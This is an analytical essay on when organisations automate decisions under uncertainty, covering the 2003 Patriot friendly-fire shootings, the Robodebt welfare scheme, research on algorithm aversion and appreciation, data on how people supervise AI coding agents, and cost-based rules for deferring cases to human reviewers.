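The Patriot system shows how an automatic mode can be reused in conditions it does not suit. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Once a person gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where its users would have tolerated very high risks. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all share.

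When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, which the designers had included because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. From 1988 the Army upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for an operator to control each step. Crews then used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, according to official figures, but a congressional report put the total below 9 percent. The Army was still confident in the system after the war, and Hawley reports that it then reduced its crews' training and experience. Using the automatic mode was normal practice by 2003.

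The first shooting took place at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery shot it down after mistaking it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would have threatened the battery itself.

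The computer made this classification by comparing the aircraft's flight with stored criteria. The British Board of Inquiry found those criteria too general, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide when the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. The battery then queried the aircraft electronically. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device that answers such queries automatically, but no answer came. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, named the failure of the Tornado's IFF as a contributory factor.

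The crew therefore saw a symbol that the system had labelled a missile, and they knew the object had not answered. They had little other information because their battery was operating on its own. The Register (2004) quotes a description of them as inexperienced and without equipment that could have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched, and both men in the Tornado died. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

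A person launched the missile, so the decision was formally human. But the crew had no independent evidence to check the machine's label against, so in practice the label determined the decision.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give them a second look before any launch. Hawley reconstructs how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

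1. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, and did not intend them to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or did not remember at that moment. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
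4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The safeguard also had a weakness. Commanders had tried to replace a veto with a required approval, but the order that counted as approval sounded like preparation, and the director gave it without realising what it would do.

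After the second shooting, the US Air Force required the batteries to get specific permission each time they fired, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a short-range ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could grant that permission, so the restriction in effect removed Patriot from the fighting. By luck, no more ballistic missiles needed stopping, so nobody learned what harm the extra human control would have done.

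### Is the flight path the easy part?

One explanation for this history is that armies automate air defence because a computer can calculate a missile's path, and that the systems fail over whose aircraft they have detected, which no computer can calculate. The first half is sound. Once a ballistic missile's engine has burned out, gravity and air resistance determine most of its flight. If we ignore the air, its height after *t* seconds is

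*h = h₀ + ut − ½gt²*

where *h₀* is its height when the engine stops, *u* its upward speed at that moment and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A few radar readings are enough to estimate *h₀* and *u*, and the computer can then work out where to send an interceptor. Nothing in the equation depends on who owns the object.

The results of the 2003 invasion of Iraq seem to fit. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had dealt with human factors in the system, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, the task for which the Army had begun using the system's automatic mode, and two destroyed friendly aircraft.

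The second half of the explanation is less accurate. A crew has to establish both what an object is and whose it is, and in both shootings the system was wrong about what it was. The radar measured the Tornado's movements, but the software misclassified the aircraft as a missile because the two can sometimes fly in similar ways. On 2 April, a sensor failure made the system display a missile where there was none, which a perfect method for telling friend from foe would not have corrected.

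If the criteria were stricter and the software accepted only objects that fly exactly like a known missile, it would miss a real one that came in a little slower or at an unusual angle. Whoever sets the criteria has to choose between missing more missiles and endangering more aircraft. The correct balance depends on how many of each are in the sky, which changes from one war to the next.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is supposed to identify friendly aircraft, but a missing reply is ambiguous, because it could mean a missile or a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the objects matching the missile criteria include 20 friendly aircraft for every real missile, and that IFF fails on one aircraft in 20. Since missiles never reply, there will be, on average, one silent friendly aircraft for every silent missile, and a crew that fires whenever it gets no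 reply will be wrong half the time. The crew can't work this out during the engagement because they know neither number. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that the task force was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. Tests had also revealed the classification errors, but the 2007 review found that this information had not reached the crews' training or procedures.

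Leaving the decision to a person doesn't remove the difficulty. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. He decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had access to the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The uncertainty was similar on both ships, so uncertainty alone can't explain the shooting. The *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

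Such mistakes still happen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that US Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment after the Navy shot down one of its own jets.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is a more doubtful example. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reported that US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, noted that officials had not publicly confirmed the second account. According to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, which could mean either a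 ground-based missile or a pilot's mistake. Until an official inquiry establishes who fired and how, the incident can't count as evidence about automated air defence.

### Robodebt and the cost of staff

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, helps to separate the cost of staff from the pressure of time as reasons for automating, because its decisions were not urgent. Officials could have waited weeks for a payslip, and some of the income in question was several years old. The main account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered in July 2023.

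People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office recorded the total that each employer had paid them over a year or part of one. A computer looked for discrepancies between the two. In the online version of the scheme, which began in 2016, people received a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If someone didn't respond or couldn't supply the details, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt from the result.

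Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims support only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year. Averaging gives

*26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight*

so the computer credits her with 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

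The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. To keep the numbers simple, imagine a payment of 500 dollars a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. With no income, she is entitled to the full 500, and over 13 fortnights she receives 6,500. On an income of 1,000 dollars, she would be entitled to only

*500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100 dollars a fortnight*

or 1,300 in all. The system would therefore demand 5,200 dollars from a woman who owes nothing. The months in which she worked can't cancel the error, because she received no benefit then that the averaging could have shown to be too low.

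If she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, the same calculation would have been correct. Averaging fails for people who move in and out of work, and many people need income support precisely because their work is irregular. The designers had applied the rule where its central assumption, steady earnings, was least likely to hold. As with the Tornado, the conclusion could be false even when the data were accurate, whether the data were the radar's measurement of an aircraft's speed or the tax office's total.

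The government could also have obtained the missing facts. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask an employer for payroll records when a person had no payslips. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left people to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier.

Staff costs help explain why. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017, reported that officers had previously handled about 20,000 cases a year, and that the department planned close to 800,000 for 2016–17. If each file takes two hours and an officer works 1,600 hours a year, 20,000 files need 25 officers and 800,000 need 1,000. The government had also promised large savings from recovered overpayments, and each employer that an officer had to contact would have reduced those savings.

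An honest mistake about a rule does not explain the whole scheme. The Royal Commission, which called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not comply with social security law. The scheme went ahead, and the government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a court case brought by a welfare recipient. A Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

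Some designers may therefore have mistaken an uncertain matter for a settled one, but others had reason to know better. Institutions can find it convenient to treat a fact as settled when checking it would cost money. The uncertainty about people's fortnightly income existed before the department automated more of the process, but the added automation allowed it to act on that uncertainty hundreds of thousands of times before the courts stopped it.

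### Where automation stays in stable conditions

Many other organisations do the opposite and use the most automation where conditions are most certain. In a chemical plant, a controller may keep a tank at 80 degrees by measuring the temperature many times a minute and adjusting a valve, without an operator approving each adjustment. The task meets Cummings's condition about reliable sensors, and the valve has a known effect. Operators usually do more during start-up or when something unusual happens.

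Engineers often make the surroundings more predictable before they automate. Driverless metro trains run on tracks closed to cars and pedestrians, and industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences. These machines are at least as automated as a Patriot battery, and many make decisions all day without human approval. They attract little attention because their designers removed most of the uncertainty.

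In aviation, uncertain conditions sometimes lead to less automation and sometimes to more. On Air France 447, the autopilot handled the stable part of the flight but disconnected when the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. In thick fog, airlines rely on automatic landing because the pilots can't see the runway well enough. The fog barely affects the radio beams that guide the aircraft, so conditions that are uncertain for the pilots are fairly clear for the autopilot, provided that the equipment on the ground and in the cockpit is working. A comparison of automation with uncertainty therefore has to specify who is uncertain, since a machine may have a sensor that a person lacks.

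During the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, before anyone understood what had gone wrong, and emergency pumps automatically began to supply cooling water. The operators then reduced the flow because they misread the state of the plant. The automatic response was better than the human one in these highly uncertain conditions because stopping a reactor and keeping it cool is the right response to many different faults, so the system could respond correctly without identifying the fault.

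Air defence has no safe response to uncertainty, because firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may kill the people the system protects. Robodebt did have a safe response, since the department could have waited to issue a debt until somebody had seen the payslips. The delay would have cost the department money but harmed no claimant.

### How often is "often"?

Automation and uncertainty do coincide in real cases, but these cases can't show how often that happens. Bode and Watts chose their five detailed incidents because each had gone wrong and left a public record of what the operators did. They also included some of the 28 systems in their catalogue because those systems had played a part in well-known airline disasters. Choosing cases this way is sensible for learning how oversight fails, but it is a poor way to estimate the failure rate.

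An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose 900 highly automated systems work in stable conditions and 100 work in uncertain ones. Over ten years, 1 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second have a failure serious enough for an official inquiry. This leads to 9 inquiries into systems in stable conditions and 30 into systems in uncertain ones. Uncertain conditions therefore account for 77 percent of the inquiry reports, although only 10 percent of the systems work in them.

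The Patriot figures need similar care. Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is a terrible record, and the Army called the rate unacceptable. But the figure counts only the occasions when a battery fired. It leaves out the thousands of flights that passed Patriot batteries safely during the invasion, which makes the system look more dangerous than it was for an average flight. It also leaves out near misses, which makes the system look safer. On 25 March, for example, a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery.

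The word "often" is therefore justified only for a limited class of tasks. Designers have little choice but to automate when an attack leaves only seconds to respond or a signal takes minutes to arrive, however unclear the situation. They do have a choice when the pressure comes from the number of cases or the cost of staff, though a government may still choose automation, as Robodebt shows. The heading is probably false for automated systems in general, since so many of them control temperatures, trains and assembly lines. To measure how often it is true for air defence alone, a researcher would need to know how many hours crews spend in automatic mode, in what kind of airspace, and how many of those hours end without incident. Armies do not routinely publish such records.

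## Do people trust machines more or less as uncertainty grows?

Organisations sometimes automate decisions even when the facts are unclear, but individuals who are free to choose often reject automation in those cases. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. But in other experiments, people relied on algorithms more as tasks became harder. The difference between tasks that are hard for a person and outcomes that nobody can predict explains much of this conflict.

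Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a superior algorithm. They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, which would include Goldberg's models of his clinicians. Their participants were less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but were more tolerant of their own mistakes.

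According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers speak of algorithm aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably better, while others include any basic disapproval of algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that preferring a person is not a mistake when people perform better than the algorithm.

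### Why people may prefer a worse forecaster

Dietvorst and Bharti tested this at Chicago Booth, according to the business school's account of their research. Participants made forecasts in tasks that were more or less predictable, and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast, like anyone's, fell as the task became less predictable. As predictability fell, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

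Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by *diminishing sensitivity to error*, which means that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast that misses by 2 seems much worse than a perfect one, but a miss of 12 seems only slightly worse than a miss of 10. A square root has this property, so we can use it as an illustration:

*dissatisfaction = √error*

Increasing an error from 0 to 2 adds 1.41 to a person's dissatisfaction, while increasing it from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30. An algorithm whose error is two units smaller than a person's therefore has an obvious advantage in a predictable task but a barely noticeable one in an unpredictable task.

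That alone would not make anyone prefer the worse forecaster. The worse forecaster must also have a better chance of being almost exactly right, or people must believe it does. Suppose a benefits officer has to estimate what a self-employed claimant will earn next month. A formula misses by €400 every time. The officer is exactly right half the time and misses by €1,000 the other half.

| | Average error | Average dissatisfaction |
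|---|---|---|
| Formula | 4 | √4 = 2 |
| Officer | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58 |

The officer's average error is larger, but someone with this kind of sensitivity would still choose him. Participants did much the same when choosing between two forecasting models with equal average performance. They preferred the one more likely to give a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off.

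Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, extended the argument in 16 further studies. He gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with high numbers more common. A model that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 3.2, which can never be exactly right. Anyone who mainly wants to be exactly right should predict 5, the most common result, and Dietvorst found that people do tend to predict the most likely outcome. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be disagreement about what makes a forecast good.

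Whether this preference is sensible depends on the consequences of errors. If the agency loses a euro for every euro of error, average error is the right measure and choosing the officer wastes money. In air defence, an interceptor that misses a missile by 500 metres is no worse than one that misses by 400, so it makes sense to care mainly about the chance of a hit.

Dietvorst and Bharti, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, conclude that persuading people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain fields "is not a case of waiting until technology improves". They reason that even the best possible forecaster of next quarter's sales would often be wrong. But people's choices depend on what they believe an algorithm can do. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might expect a machine learning system to become nearly perfect because it improves with experience,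 though he had not tested this.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), reached an apparently opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier participants' answers. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

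*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

When people guessed a man's weight and then received advice, they moved an average of 45 percent of the way toward the advice if it came from "an algorithm", compared with 30 percent if it came from "people". For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and settled on 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 45 percent.

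| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how attractive one stranger will find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

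In another experiment, 403 people had to estimate how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing the state, they chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

These results show a preference for algorithms over other people, but participants still relied on algorithms too little. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm averaged 314 people's estimates. One more guess could add almost nothing to that average, so anyone who wanted to be accurate should have adopted it outright, but participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

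Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. In three experiments with a total of 1,500 people, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, then received advice supposedly from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 11 percentage points more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs, and the gap grew by 3.6 points on hard ones. The increase was almost the same in the other two experiments.

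The increase is reliable but small. In the first experiment, people gave about 15 points more weight to advice on the hard photographs whatever its source, so difficulty mostly made them more willing to take any advice. In the third experiment, the advice was sometimes double the true number. Participants reduced the weight they gave this bad advice by 11 points when it came from the crowd and by slightly more, over 14 points, when it came from the algorithm.

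People can also rely more on a machine when it is less accurate. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people explored data on a screen while an AI system suggested items to look at. Those with the harder task used 57 percent of the suggestions, while those with the easier task used 50 percent, even though the system was less accurate on the harder task. The effect was small, and both groups rarely accepted irrelevant suggestions.

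### Difficulty and unpredictability

A person may find it hard to estimate the number of people in a crowd photograph, but a good enough program could count them exactly. No program can be sure how many hours of overtime an employer will offer next month. Difficulty therefore lowers only the person's chance of a near-perfect answer, while unpredictability also lowers the program's.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse people's choices. Suppose that on a hard photograph, the officer has a 20 percent chance of being nearly right and the machine has a 95 percent chance. Even if he greatly overrates himself, he will probably take the machine's answer. For next month's overtime, suppose his chance is 15 percent and the machine's is 20 percent. If he overrates his own chance by only ten points, he will think he has better odds than the machine and choose himself.

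This distinction reconciles Bogert and colleagues with Dietvorst and Bharti fairly well, but it does not fully explain Logg and colleagues' results. Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm more weight even when forecasting song charts and romantic attraction, which are hard to predict. One reason is that the algorithm was competing with other people's advice, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti's participants could choose their own forecasts. Logg and colleagues also did not vary how predictable each task was. Even if 66 percent of people choose an algorithm at one level of uncertainty, that share could fall as uncertainty rises. A better test would vary difficulty and unpredictability separately while people chose between their own answer and the machine's.

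*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) summarises earlier research as showing that people appreciate algorithms more when a task has an objectively right answer. But its category of uncertain tasks includes both predictions of someone's future job performance and matters of taste, such as recommending a film. A person may reject a film recommendation because they think a program cannot know what they enjoy, which has little to do with how likely a perfect forecast is.

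People don't always seek variable results either. In *Information foraging with an oracle*, players in a gem-collecting task called on a helper more often when it reduced uncertainty without lowering their expected score. Diminishing sensitivity may therefore be a better description of how people judge forecast errors than of how they gamble with points.

A hard decision can lead people to seek help only if they notice that it is hard. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites evidence that people accept or reject an algorithm's advice based largely on how confident they are in their own decision. That confidence can be misplaced, as Kahneman's certainty about his officer candidates showed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) identifies an illusion of competence as an obstacle to relying on AI appropriately.

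Professional experience can have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues gave four tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber sanctions, to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received the algorithm's advice. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because the two groups differed in many other ways and the comparison covered only three forecasts.

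### Advice from AI systems

People have no reason to trust a language model's answer less if they can't see that it is uncertain, and fluent wording can hide that uncertainty. In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported experiments in which people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the wording reflected the model's own confidence.

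*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* suggests that people's preference for human advice weakens when they know how accurate each source is. In two studies, people received advice from both humans and AI and could compare it with their own information, to which they gave the most weight. Human advice had more influence than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but this difference disappeared in the second study, where accuracy varied between advisers.

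### Who chooses the machine?

Participants in these experiments usually decide for themselves whether to rely on the machine, and they receive any bonus. In a benefits office, the agency buys the system, a supplier sets its defaults, the officer works with it and the claimant is affected by the result. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not design the automatic mode, and the people who received Robodebt letters had no say in how the computer averaged their income. The use of a system therefore doesn't show that its operators trust it.

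An organisation also has reason to judge the same algorithm differently. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year can average its errors over many cases, much as Knight's business does with its losses. It will prefer the method with the lower average error, especially if that method saves time or staff. The claimant has only one claim and wants that decision to be right. Diminishing sensitivity could therefore lead her to refuse an algorithm that the agency has good reason to install.

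Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether employees will accept a company's use of algorithms for hiring, and whether the public will accept similar use by a government department. They list several reasons for resistance besides doubts about accuracy, including a desire for control and moral discomfort at being judged by a machine. Better accuracy figures would not necessarily overcome these two objections.

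Fear of blame can make people either less or more willing to rely on a machine. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that managers hesitate to use AI in uncertain conditions because a sensible choice may look wrong in hindsight. But Sunstein and Gaffe give an example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projection to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong. An officer might go along with a machine's refusal of a claim for the same reason, even if he would never let the machine decide his own claim.

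The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that this need not increase automatically with its abilities. The same model could be required to ask before every action in one product and be free to work alone in another.

### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents, which can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages, provide evidence of what people do at work, outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its models in late 2025 and early 2026, including in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is level 5 on the ten-step scale. Users can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem, which is closer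 to level 7.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

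People were also less involved in complex work. When agents worked through Anthropic's interface for outside developers, 87 percent of their actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. This resembles the experiments in which reliance rose with difficulty, but it need not mean that complexity makes people more trusting. Complex tasks may have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and experienced users may be more likely to attempt them. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

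Experience may not explain the change in people's behaviour. Users who found Claude Code unreliable may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained could have been more trusting from the start. Some may have changed a default setting because it annoyed them. Anthropic also sells the product and studied only its own models. Most of the evidence on experience comes from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic warns that users may behave differently in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

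The hardest thing to learn from such data is whether the agent deserved the trust. An interruption does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even if every interruption did stop a mistake, the rate would not reveal how many mistakes got through. These invented figures show why:

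| User | Turns with a mistake | Share of mistakes stopped | Turns interrupted | Turns with a missed mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Experienced, more skilled at checking | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Experienced, attempting harder tasks | 30% | 30% | 9% | 21% |

Both experienced users interrupt in 9 percent of turns, but one misses a mistake in 1 percent of turns and the other in 21 percent. Counting interruptions in more sessions would not reveal this difference. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but even with a sample that large, someone would still have to check the work that users let through to find the mistakes they missed.

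## When should a machine pass a case to a person?

In *deferral*, a machine settles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. This takes less of an officer's time than checking every decision, and it can catch mistakes that would be missed if no one checked. The agency has to decide how likely the machine must be to be right before it settles a case alone. That depends on how much harm a mistake does, how much time and money a review takes, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

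### The deferral rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the original "reject option" for programs that recognise patterns. A program that can decline to answer makes fewer errors, but someone else must handle the cases it rejects. Chow's rule selects which cases to reject so that the program makes as few errors as possible for a given number of rejections.

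A version for the benefits office needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's decision is right, *C* the cost of a wrong decision, *h* the cost of a review and *e* the probability that the officer gets this case wrong. If the machine keeps the case, the expected loss is *(1 − p)C*. If it defers, the agency pays for the review and still bears the cost of the officer's mistakes, so the expected loss is *h + eC*. The machine should therefore defer when

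*(1 − p)C > h + eC*

Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives

*p < 1 − h/C − e*

Suppose a wrong decision costs €100, a review costs €2 and the officer is wrong in 5 percent of such cases. A review then has an expected loss of €2 + 0.05 × €100 = €7, so the machine should decide a claim itself only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93. If that chance is 90 percent, deciding the claim has an expected loss of €10, and the machine should pass it to the officer. At 95 percent the expected loss is €5, and the machine should decide the claim itself.

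*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a form of Chow's rule in which a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the program rejects a case when its best answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. This is the same formula, but it assumes that the reviewer never errs. An agency that made that assumption would set its threshold at 0.98 and pay officers to review claims on which the machine was 96 percent reliable, even though the officers would make more mistakes than the machine.

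Mistakes also differ in cost, so the same confidence can justify an automatic approval but not an automatic refusal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the smallest expected loss unless that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting the case (here, passing it to a person). Suppose a wrongful refusal costs €100 and a wrongful payment €20. If the machine is 90 percent sure that a claimant is not entitled, refusing has an expected loss of €10 and paying one of €18. Both exceed the €7 for a review, so an officer should see the claim. If the machine is 90 percent sure that the claimant is entitled, paying has an expected loss of only €2, which is less than the €7 for a review, so the machine should pay.

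### Two ways the rule can fail

The agency has to estimate *p* and *e*, and a mistake in either can send cases to the wrong place.

Suppose the machine reports a confidence of 0.95 for a group of claims, but only 80 percent of its decisions on them are right. Because 0.95 is above the threshold, it decides the claims itself. The expected loss is €20 per claim, compared with €7 if an officer had handled it. Over 1,000 claims, the machine makes about 200 wrong decisions, while officers would have made about 50. The machine is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match its accuracy. Officers have no chance to notice this because the machine passes none of these claims to them.

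The second failure occurs when a case is hard for people too. If the officer is wrong 25 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.02 − 0.25 = 0.73. A machine that is right 80 percent of the time should now decide the claim, since the expected loss is €20 with the machine and €27 with the officer. An agency that sends every uncertain case to a person would wrongly send this one to the officer. Meehl's clinicians similarly had to forecast uncertain outcomes, and a formula still did better.

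### Learning to defer

An officer's error rate varies with the kind of claim, and a machine can learn the pattern from past decisions. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways to build a system that can reject cases. Engineers can train a program to answer and then add a rule for rejecting cases, or they can train the program and the rule together.

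In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the term *learning to defer* for a kind of training that takes the person's abilities into account. Each past case in the training data comes with the correct answer and the decision that a person made. The program learns what to answer and whether to answer at all, and the training minimises

*total loss = machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps + person's mistakes on the cases it defers + cost of the reviews*

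The machine's mistakes on deferred cases don't count, so the training can concentrate on the cases it will keep.

These invented figures show how the result can differ from a fixed threshold. The costs are the same as before.

| Kind of claim | Machine is right | Officer is right | Expected loss, machine | Expected loss, officer | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a payroll mismatch | 85% | 97% | €15 | €5 | Officer |
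| Self-employed person with irregular income | 85% | 75% | €15 | €27 | Machine |

A threshold of 0.93 would send both kinds of claim to the officer. A machine trained to defer would send only the first kind, which the officer can settle by phoning the employer.

The method requires reliable records of which past decisions were right, and many organisations don't have them. The officers' error rate may also change once the machine takes over the simple claims, which is the kind of effect Dekker and Woods warned about.

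### When each side sees something different

A machine bases its confidence on the data it receives, so it can't allow for a payslip that the claimant has just put on the officer's desk. The person also lacks some information. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) studied what this means for design when the handover goes the other way, with a person deciding whether to pass a case to a machine that then acts without review.

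One example in the paper is a shopping agent, a program that buys things online for its user. The shopper knows how much she needs an item but not the market conditions, while the agent has information about the market but not about her needs. We can use this example to interpret the paper's grid of 16 equally likely situations, where each number is the highest price she should pay. Her information identifies only the row, and the agent's identifies only the column.

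| Shopper's needs | Market A | Market B | Market C | Market D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the gap between the chosen price and the correct one. In row 3 the shopper always gets the price right. In each other row her best choice is the average, 12, which gives an average loss of 272.

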